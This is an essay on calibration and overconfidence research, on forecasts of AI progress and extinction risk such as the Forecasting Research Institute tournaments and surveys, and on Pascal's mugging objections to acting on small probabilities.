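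Fischhoff and colleagues tested whether people mean the large odds they write down by offering a bet on every answer to which a participant had given odds of 50 to 1 or better. The player paid $1 for each wrong answer. For every answer in the bet, right or wrong, the experimenter drew a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones, and paid the player $1 if it was red. A calibrated player would at least break even on average. Thirteen people played for real money. They had given such odds to 387 answers and were wrong on 46 of them, or 12%, while the bag would yield about eight red chips. They evidently believed their odds at the level of 50 to 1, but the bet didn't test whether anyone would have risked $1 million to win $1.

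### The phone book

In the other experiment Alexander cites, people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained the number of entries in the Boston phone book. He reported that they were wrong 40% of the time. The result comes from a study by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, published in 1982, which Yudkowsky describes a little differently. In his account, the phone-book question was about the number of "Physicians and Surgeons" in the Boston Yellow Pages, and it was one of several questions, including one about total American egg production. Across 1,000 answers, the true value fell outside the range 426 times, compared with about 20 for a calibrated group.

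Alexander guessed that if people had been asked for a range with only a one in a million chance of error, at least 5% would still have got it wrong. Alpert and Raiffa came close to testing this. They asked one group of 35 people for upper and lower bounds, each with 99.9% certainty, and the true value fell outside the range 40% of the time instead of 0.2%. Another group gave "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, and the true value fell outside them 38% of the time. People barely widened their ranges when asked for much more certainty, so Alexander's guess seems cautious, at least for questions this obscure.

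Alpert and Raiffa trained a new group by scoring their answers, explaining calibration at length and describing the earlier failures. The rate of surprises fell from 34% to 19%, still more than nine times the 2% it should have been.

### From trivia to forecasts

The trivia experiments test whether people can distinguish being fairly sure from being almost certain, an ability forecasters also need. They can't measure how often people are wrong about the distant future.

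Studies of experts and of everyday forecasts found similar problems. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did. If the engineers' errors had been independent, seven calibrated experts would all miss only once in 128 attempts. In another study, psychology students named a date by which they were 99% sure they would finish an academic project, and only 45% finished by then. The students were predicting their own work over months, which ought to be far easier than predicting a technology over a century.

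People are typically too confident on hard tests and much less so on easy ones, where they may even be underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Because of it, an error rate from a test of obscure facts can't simply be applied to other subjects. For example, if people who say "one in a million" are wrong 5% of the time, it doesn't follow that human-level AI must have a 5% chance.

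The philosopher Kevin Dorst raises a more basic objection in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2021). He accepts that people often make more mistakes than they expect, but denies that this alone shows they are irrational. Researchers measure how confident people are and how often they are right. To call someone overconfident, researchers also need to know how confident that person should have been, given their evidence. They usually assume that a reasonable person would be calibrated.

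Dorst shows that this can fail. Suppose an urn contains 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and somebody will draw one coin and toss it a hundred times. You should be 60% confident of heads on each toss, but either all hundred tosses will be heads or none will, so you are certain to be badly miscalibrated even though you have reasoned perfectly. An earlier draft, *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst, 2020), makes a similar point by giving readers the answers to three trivia questions, inviting them to be 100% sure, and then revealing that all three answers were false. It also argues that we should expect the hard-easy effect even from perfectly rational people.

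Dorst still counts it as evidence of overconfidence if a test draws questions at random from a textbook and only 60% of the opinions someone holds with 80% confidence are true, so long as we know nothing else that would explain the errors. He advises people to use calibration to improve their own judgments, but to be wary of using it to call others irrational. His criticism doesn't undermine the part of Alexander's argument that matters most for AI. A sceptic deciding how far to trust their own "one in a million" needs to know how often people are wrong when they feel that sure, whether or not those people were being reasonable. At odds of a million to one, bad luck with the evidence is also a weak excuse for an error, because a reasonable person would allow more than a one in a million chance that their information was wrong.

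The urn example also applies to the 27 volumes of predictions. Many statements about what AI will never do depend on the same few beliefs about what intelligence requires. If those beliefs are wrong, the statements fail together, as the tosses do. A sceptic could be right about AI for decades and then be wrong about hundreds of things at once, so a long run of correct predictions is less reassuring than it looks.

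### What practised forecasters said in 2022

Trivia players have little practice at giving probabilities, unlike superforecasters, who are selected for their unusually accurate record on short-range forecasts, in this case of up to about two years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 superforecasters together with 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, the participants estimated dangers to humanity and exchanged arguments, and they could earn money for persuading others.

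The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% and 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even though participants had financial incentives to persuade one another.

These estimates predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament ended. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19%. People already worried about AI may have been more willing to join and to stay. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities for every kind of catastrophe, which is some further support for low estimates.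 But even the superforecasters, who were less worried than the experts, gave 0.38%, which is 3,800 times one in a million.

### How the question changes the answer

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten example probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then estimated the chance of each disaster by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

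This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000. With the earlier form of the question, the typical graduate looked as worried as an expert, but with this one the typical graduate gave a probability thirty times lower than the one in a million that Alexander had found astonishing.

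The likely cause is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own guesses towards it. But the institute changed both the format and the examples, so the result can't show how much of the effect came from the "1-in-X" format and how much from examples such as lightning. One reader of the announcement thought the rare examples mattered most. Another thought people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, and so use different numbers to express the same feeling that something is possible but very unlikely. A cleaner test would give some people percentages with rare examples and others odds with common ones.

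The 2015 calculator had a similar problem. The lowest probability on its menu was 0.01%, which suggested that sensible answers were no lower, so the commenter who complained was right about the design. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million would have had to choose a number a hundred times too high, and the calculator would have exaggerated the value of their career in AI safety by the same factor. A blank box with examples at both ends of the scale would have been fairer.

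The format effect also weakens Alexander's argument from surveys of AI researchers. The most-cited researchers' answers were 70,000 times higher than one in a million, a gap that seemed too large for a biased sample to explain, but changing the format and examples produced a larger gap among graduates. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. That is plausible, but the institute had tried the second format only on the public. A commenter pointed out that even if the effect on experts were a hundred times smaller, their estimates would still fall enormously.

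None of this supports an estimate of one in a million either. If the same people can answer both 2% and 1 in 30 million, they probably had no definite probability in mind, and a blog commenter's "one in a million" may only mean "no".

### How low estimates of AI progress have fared

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. One was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

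Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the same pattern on three standard language-model tests, covering mathematics problems, exam questions in many subjects and reading comprehension. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

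An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so the olympiad result alone doesn't show that superforecasters are badly calibrated. Their forecasts were too low on all four questions, which is stronger evidence, but the questions are closely related and a single mistake about the pace of AI could explain all four errors. Forecasters also don't always underestimate technology. The same people were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

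The error has continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months.

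In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

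The panel's 80% estimate for human-level AI this century is 800,000 times the 2015 commenter's. The definitions differ slightly, and the panel's estimate might be too high, but a long series of AI successes has made the commenter's figure look less plausible each year. Sceptics today would have to answer Alexander's 2015 question of how they knew that human-level AI would not come, and also explain why progress that keeps exceeding forecasts will stop short of it.

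### What progress does not settle about catastrophe

Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress could still be right about extinction. The olympiad result shows that machines can solve hard mathematics problems, but not whether they would harm anyone. Experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, but that is little reason to trust their higher estimates of extinction risk. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk.

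Better forecasters may not solve this soon. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less ordinary ones. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which language models estimate the risk of catastrophe (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). A good record on next year's elections is as uncertain a guide to a model's forecasts about extinction as it is to a superforecaster's.

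The most recent expert estimates depend heavily on how fast AI advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about the risk of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. "Slow" means that AI remains a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%, respectively.

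These are not probabilities of extinction, so a person could accept all of them and still give extinction a far lower probability. Some much higher figures are for milder events. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts in the MIT study gave a one in five chance that, within five years, AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions. That is a lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity, which would be more than 800 million people.

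Committed sceptics have given lower estimates, though not near-zero ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed their differences. The sceptical group gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which is 1,200 times one in a million, and the concerned group gave 20%.

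Progress in AI has also made a one in a million chance of catastrophe harder to defend. In 2015, a sceptic could justify much of that low estimate by doubting that human-level AI would ever arrive. If it has an 80% chance of arriving, a sceptic who keeps the total at one in a million must put the chance of catastrophe once it exists at no more than about 1.25 in a million, so almost all of their confidence must now rest on the claim that such AI would be safe.

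## Whether the argument leads to Pascal's mugging

Alexander expected readers to ask whether they could still dismiss a stranger with a frightening enough story if they can't dismiss an AI catastrophe by calling it a one in a million chance. This is the problem of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to require an absurd choice. Yudkowsky coined the name in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a short story in *Pascal's mugging* (2009).

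A mugger stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will return tomorrow with ten times the money. Pascal puts the chance of that at one in a thousand. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, but Pascal thinks he is much less likely to bring back that much, since he probably doesn't have it. So the mugger claims magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal gives him a one in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering. Pascal chooses by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The deal is therefore worth:

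10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 days

Pascal hands over the wallet because he values every extra day of life as much as the last, without limit, and because his credence that the mugger will deliver doesn't shrink as fast as the promised reward grows.

### Matthews's objection

In August 2015 Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox about a weekend at an effective altruism conference at Google. People there had told him that even a "very, very, very small" chance of reducing AI risk outweighs all work on global poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. In the part of his answer reprinted in a blog post, *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), a wizard announces that humanity will go extinct unless you give him $10 for a spell. By the conference-goers' reasoning you should pay, even if you hardly believe him.

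The 10^52 is Bostrom's estimate for a future in which people travel between solar systems and run human minds on computers. Matthews asked what a $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would achieve. It might cut the chance that AI kills everyone by 10^-17, or by only 10^-65:

- 10^52 × 10^-17 = 10^35 expected lives saved
- 10^52 × 10^-65 = 10^-13 expected lives saved

(Alexander and his readers also wrote the smaller figure as 10^-66 or 10^-67, but Matthews's multiplication implies 10^-65.) The first donation would be very worthwhile and the second a waste, and Matthews had no faith that anybody understands the risk well enough to tell them apart. This is a serious objection to the method, whatever one thinks of AI. If a donor can make up either input and nobody can show that it is wrong, the donor cannot use the calculation to decide whether to give.

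In expected value theory, however, ignorance doesn't make the donation worthless. A donor who gives the two figures equal chances should average them, and can still expect to save 5 × 10^34 lives. One who spreads their belief evenly over every power of ten from 10^-17 down to 10^-65 gets an average of about 2 × 10^-19, or 2 × 10^33 expected lives saved. The most optimistic figure dominates the average even when the donor thinks it is probably wrong. The mugger's argument relies on the same effect, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the whole calculation.

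### Alexander's chain of coincidences

Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes*. He agreed that arguments from tiny probabilities are on shaky ground, and said that the AI risk movement seldom uses them. He objected to 10^-65 itself. To show how small it is, he imagined a researcher about to switch on a hostile superintelligence when a tornado sucks him into the air, followed by several more misfortunes and strokes of luck:

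| Event | Alexander's probability |
|---|---|
| A tornado picks him up in a given second | 10^-12 |
| A meteorite hits him | 10^-16 |
| Terrorists blow him up | 10^-15 |
| Trump and Sanders are the candidates in 2016 | 10^-4 |
| The election is a tie | 10^-2 |
| He wins the Powerball lottery twice in a row | 10^-16 |

Multiplied together, these come to 10^-65. Anyone who gives a donation that chance of averting catastrophe is claiming that the donation is no likelier to work than this story is to happen. (The 10^-4 was probably overconfident too. Within a year Trump had won his party's nomination and Sanders had come second for his.)

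One reader objected that such probabilities are common, since 68 rolls of a ten-sided die all come up the same with probability 10^-67. Alexander answered that he hadn't meant contrived strings of events. Another commenter, John Schilling, gave a better reply based on model error, as with the double-headed coins. He argued that 68 matching rolls are almost as likely as 20, because after 20 you should suspect that the die is rigged.

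So 10^-65 is absurd, but it is less clear that this gives donors a useful lower bound. With 10^52 lives at stake, a donation needs only a 10^-52 chance of success to save one expected life. Alexander's story without the tornado has a probability of 10^-53, so somebody who finds even this shorter version absurdly unlikely, and accepts the 10^52, should probably donate. But the case for donating then depends almost entirely on the size of the future. Several readers complained that Alexander had mocked Matthews's exponent and accepted Bostrom's without question. One defended Bostrom's number, pointing out that it comes from estimates of the energy of stars and the needs of a mind, and that a single star would still support an enormous population.

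If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, a donation needs about a one in 8 billion chance of preventing human extinction to save one expected life. At one in ten million, it saves 800 expected lives, and at one in a trillion, less than a hundredth of one. Alexander's comparison is with winning Powerball once, which he puts at one in 100 million. This doesn't help anyone choose between those figures, because it is hard to have a firm intuition about whether a $1,000 donation is more or less likely to prevent extinction than a ticket is to win.

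The comparison also ignores harm. A donation to AI safety research might speed up AI development, so the relevant number is the chance that the donation averts catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one. Each chance could be about one in a billion while the difference is far smaller, or negative. Matthews had raised this possibility. Ryan Carey, in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, answered that safety advocates also do political and strategic work, and that it would be odd if every one of their approaches made things worse. That is reasonable, but a donor still can't tell from it whether a particular approach would make things worse.

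### Why a lower credence is no escape

"On Overconfidence" ends with answers to questions Alexander expected. In the first, about muggings, he says that being extremely sure the mugger is lying doesn't protect you. If the wallet is worth c to you and you think the mugger will keep his promise with probability p, he only has to promise more than c ÷ p. If you lower that probability from one in a million to one in a trillion, he can just as easily raise his promise from over a million times the wallet's value to over a trillion times. So a sceptic who puts AI catastrophe at one in a million to avoid being mugged makes their estimate less accurate and can still be mugged.

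Alexander is right if your credence stays fixed. But Pascal's first refusal in Bostrom's story suggests that you could escape the mugging by lowering your credence as the promise gets larger. Yudkowsky noticed that a credence low enough to cancel any promise, however large, would also be too low for any evidence to overcome. You would have to keep disbelieving the mugger even after he had opened a portal and shown you the people your $5 had saved. Another proposal is to limit how much any outcome can be worth, so that extra lives count for less and less as the limit approaches. Both proposals are controversial, and neither requires thinking that AI is safe.

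There is one respect in which Alexander's reasoning does help the mugger. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest and the other half 10^-20, and Pascal is hopeless at telling them apart. Whatever he guesses, the true chance averages about 5 × 10^-17. Each mugger asks for his guess and promises 1.5 times the amount that would make the deal fair:

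- If Pascal guesses 10^-16, the promise is really worth about 0.75 of a wallet, so he should refuse.
- If he guesses 10^-20, the promise is far larger and is really worth about 7,500 wallets, so he should accept.

Pascal should therefore plan to refuse muggers who look honest and pay those who look like liars. Allowing for model error raised his lowest estimate by a factor of about 5,000, just as it raised the estimates in the collider example, so a mugger can now get his wallet with a promise about 5,000 times smaller. A larger promise would have worked even without that allowance, because the mugging is made possible by Pascal's willingness to accept any probability, however small, of a large enough prize.

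### Speculative threats and proportionate effort

Another worry is that Alexander's argument gives every speculative threat at least some minimum probability. His own example was Zar'xul, a god who does awful things to people who don't sacrifice a pig to it. He dismissed this as privileging the hypothesis, as when a Christian claims there is a 50-50 chance that Jesus is God. But he accepted that his argument obliges people to worry a great deal about global warming, in case some feedback raises temperatures far beyond what the models predict.

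That answer works better for rival gods than for separate disasters. Rival gods exclude one another, but a plague, a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe could all happen. Anyone who gave each of a thousand independent threats a 0.1% chance would have to accept a 63% chance that at least one occurs, and it is easy to think of another thousand. So 0.1% is too high to be the minimum probability for every imaginable threat. Each threat needs its own reasons, and for AI these are specific mechanisms and survey estimates thousands of times higher than one in a million. Alexander's essay supports only doubt about low estimates, which isn't evidence for any particular higher one. Critics can therefore fairly object when somebody moves from "you can't be sure it's below 1%" to "so let's call it 1%".

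He also denied that small risks would take over people's lives, because the right response to a small risk is "exactly proportional" to it. He cited a figure he hadn't confirmed, that ten times as many researchers studied dung beetles as AI risk. Someone who raised their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in a thousand might want the two fields to have equal numbers of researchers, which would not require rebuilding civilisation around AI.

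The example doesn't depend on counting future generations. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a one in a thousand chance of it means 8 million expected deaths, and a one in a million chance means 8,000. A billion-dollar programme that removed a tenth of the risk would save 800,000 expected lives in the first case, for $1,250 each, and 800 in the second, for $1.25 million each. A government could sensibly fund the programme in the first case and look for something better in the second, so the size of the estimate matters in practice.

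Once future generations count in full, proportion stops being much of a restraint. One in a million of 10^52 lives is 10^46, and no present concern can compete with that. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, shows how strange the results become with a much smaller future. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is preparing a plague, and that the brewery also makes the only vaccine but will lose its electricity unless somebody buys one more pint. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the rest of the story one in a million, so the pint has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving humanity. Ten quadrillion people might live on Earth in the future, and the pint therefore saves ten expected lives. The descendant objects that humanity will almost certainly die out some other way, but a 99% chance of that still leaves a tenth of a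 life, or 2,000 days at the mugger's 20,000 days per lifetime. (The mugger makes it 200, which is still enough to get him a drink.)

The mugger then explains that the same problem now arises with every choice. Driving to one shop might mean crashing into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant invents an equally far-fetched danger for the other shop and hopes that the two cancel out, but the mugger replies that they would have to cancel exactly, because the slightest difference would outweigh the value of the groceries. The mugger also suggests that the calculation might one day require murder.

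Balfour's story is a serious problem for anyone who maximises expected value over a vast future. It is a weak objection to "On Overconfidence", because the descendant buys the pint even though his credence is a billion times lower than the one Alexander criticised.

### Small probabilities in ordinary life

Many people who work on AI safety deny that they are relying on tiny probabilities. Carey's reply to Matthews quotes Robert Wiblin, who had spoken at the same conference. Wiblin estimated that a campaign volunteer has between a one in 100,000 and a one in 10 million chance of swinging an American presidential election. He said that people may call volunteering a poor use of time, but that he had never heard anyone reject it merely because the case for it multiplies a low probability by a large payoff.

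Wiblin later gave an example of what someone working on AI safety might believe. There is a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century and a 30% chance that harder and earlier work can solve the safety problem. Five suitable people working on it for their whole careers would add 1% of that 30%:

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0003, or 0.03%

Each person's share is 0.006%, about one in 17,000. Wiblin thought readers might well find these inputs too optimistic, or doubt that early work helps, and wanted them to argue about that instead of saying "Pascal's mugging". Critics replied that the accusation was fair of Bostrom, the field's most prominent academic, who had published an argument in which the vast size of the future makes up for a tiny chance of success. One said that most of the arguments they had heard for this work were of that kind. But the criticism doesn't apply to Wiblin's example,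 which would justify the work even if only people alive today mattered.

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis (2023) proposed a rough threshold of one in a million, at or above which worries about mugging don't apply. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse for engine failure, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. The same is true of astronomers' searches for dangerous asteroids, although Lewis puts the chance of a planet-killing impact at between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

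Lewis also explained why it is hard to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off. He estimated that crossing a road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Someone whose cut-off was one in 100,000 could ignore that risk every time, but if they crossed this way once a day for 80 years, they would have about a 21% chance of being seriously injured. Whether a risk falls below the cut-off depends on how a person divides it up, so Lewis suggested that a risk doesn't count as Pascal's mugging if any reasonable way of dividing it gives a probability of at least one in a million. He left open whether different rules apply to probabilities around 10^-60.

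These comparisons are weakened by the lack of data on AI catastrophes comparable to engineers' records of engine failures. One commenter thought this difference in evidence was what set Pascalian probabilities apart. A one in a trillion chance of saving humanity through a new asteroid survey could be worth taking at face value if good astronomical data supported it, whereas a Pascalian probability is more or less made up. Lewis preferred to discount poorly supported estimates, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then treat the results like any other probabilities. That seems the better approach, since a made-up 1% should still be treated differently from a made-up 10^-20.

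Ozy Brennan made a simpler reply in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. When Brennan asked people in AI safety for the chance of human extinction in the next decade, they gave answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. Brennan's own guess was about 1%, roughly the chance that a person has red hair. People reason about probabilities of that size all the time, but they mostly confuse themselves when the probability is one in a billion or less. A reader objected that the small probability in these arguments is the chance that the future will contain septillions of people, not the chance of extinction, and that a high risk of extinction makes it smaller still. This is a good objection to anyone who multiplies by 10^52, but not to Brennan's claim that a 1% chance of everybody dying is worth preventing for its own sake.

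### The chance of making a difference

All of Brennan's figures are for the chance of catastrophe. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in April 2026 that this is the wrong probability. In his example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You say this sounds like Pascal's mugging, and the stranger replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

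A stranger's threat of hell is not a good reason to hand over your wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, so handing it over barely changes the chance of hell. Similarly, someone could be 90% sure that AI will destroy humanity and still have practically no chance of preventing it. Alexander's asteroid example in *Stop Adding Zeroes* confuses the chance of a disaster with how much someone can change it. He told Matthews that the yearly chance of a giant impact is far greater than 10^-65, but Matthews's number was for the effect of a donation.

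Your chance of averting a catastrophe can't exceed the chance that it would otherwise occur. A sceptic who puts catastrophe at one in a million must therefore give any effort to prevent it at most a one in a million chance of succeeding. If Alexander persuades them to raise the first estimate, they can raise the second too, but they don't have to. He did consider readers who said that their estimate of the risk was irrelevant because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute couldn't do anything about it. He asked whether they had looked at three other organisations, and suspected those who hadn't of making excuses. Some of them may have been, but that doesn't show that the other organisations could do any better.

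Thornley thinks the chance of making a difference is high enough for the work to be worthwhile. The outcome is still undecided, and Thornley estimates that readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. The point about acquaintances is the weakest part of the argument. Most people are a few acquaintances away from a president, whatever issue they care about, and hardly any of them change policy. Such connections show at most that the chance is better than the stranger's "1 in a bajillion", and it could still be far too low to justify the work.

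Dividing a collective effort among its contributors gives a better estimate. If 10,000 people together reduce the risk by one percentage point, their average share is one in a million, or 8,000 expected lives each, counting only people alive today. A commenter on Thornley's post argued similarly, about the story of God's coin, that if a vast number of people could each make a tiny difference and together save everyone, it would be foolish for all of them to refuse because each contribution was tiny. Yudkowsky similarly says that any large project gives each additional dollar only a small chance of deciding the outcome. He would call funding a project a Pascalian wager only if the whole project had a tiny chance of success.

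Another commenter argued that a high risk is usually enough to justify government action, because people assume that governments could reduce the risk if they tried. Thornley agreed, but thought the assumption that an individual could reduce it was too doubtful to leave unstated. The estimate of 8,000 lives per researcher depends on researchers collectively reducing the risk by one percentage point, and nobody has evidence for that figure comparable to the aviation record. The average can also mislead a person deciding whether to join the field, since the ten-thousandth researcher may add much less than the first.

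In a forum discussion headed *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a reader added that small chances of averting doom come with small chances of causing it. The reader wrote that most people in the field believe some respected projects are making catastrophe more likely, but disagree about which ones. Thornley accepted that both chances count. Suppose a researcher takes Wiblin's 6 in 100,000 as the chance that their career averts a catastrophe, and can't tell whether the chance that it causes one is 5 or 7 in 100,000. The researcher then doesn't know whether to take the job, and neither raising the estimate of the danger nor counting 10^52 future people would resolve that.
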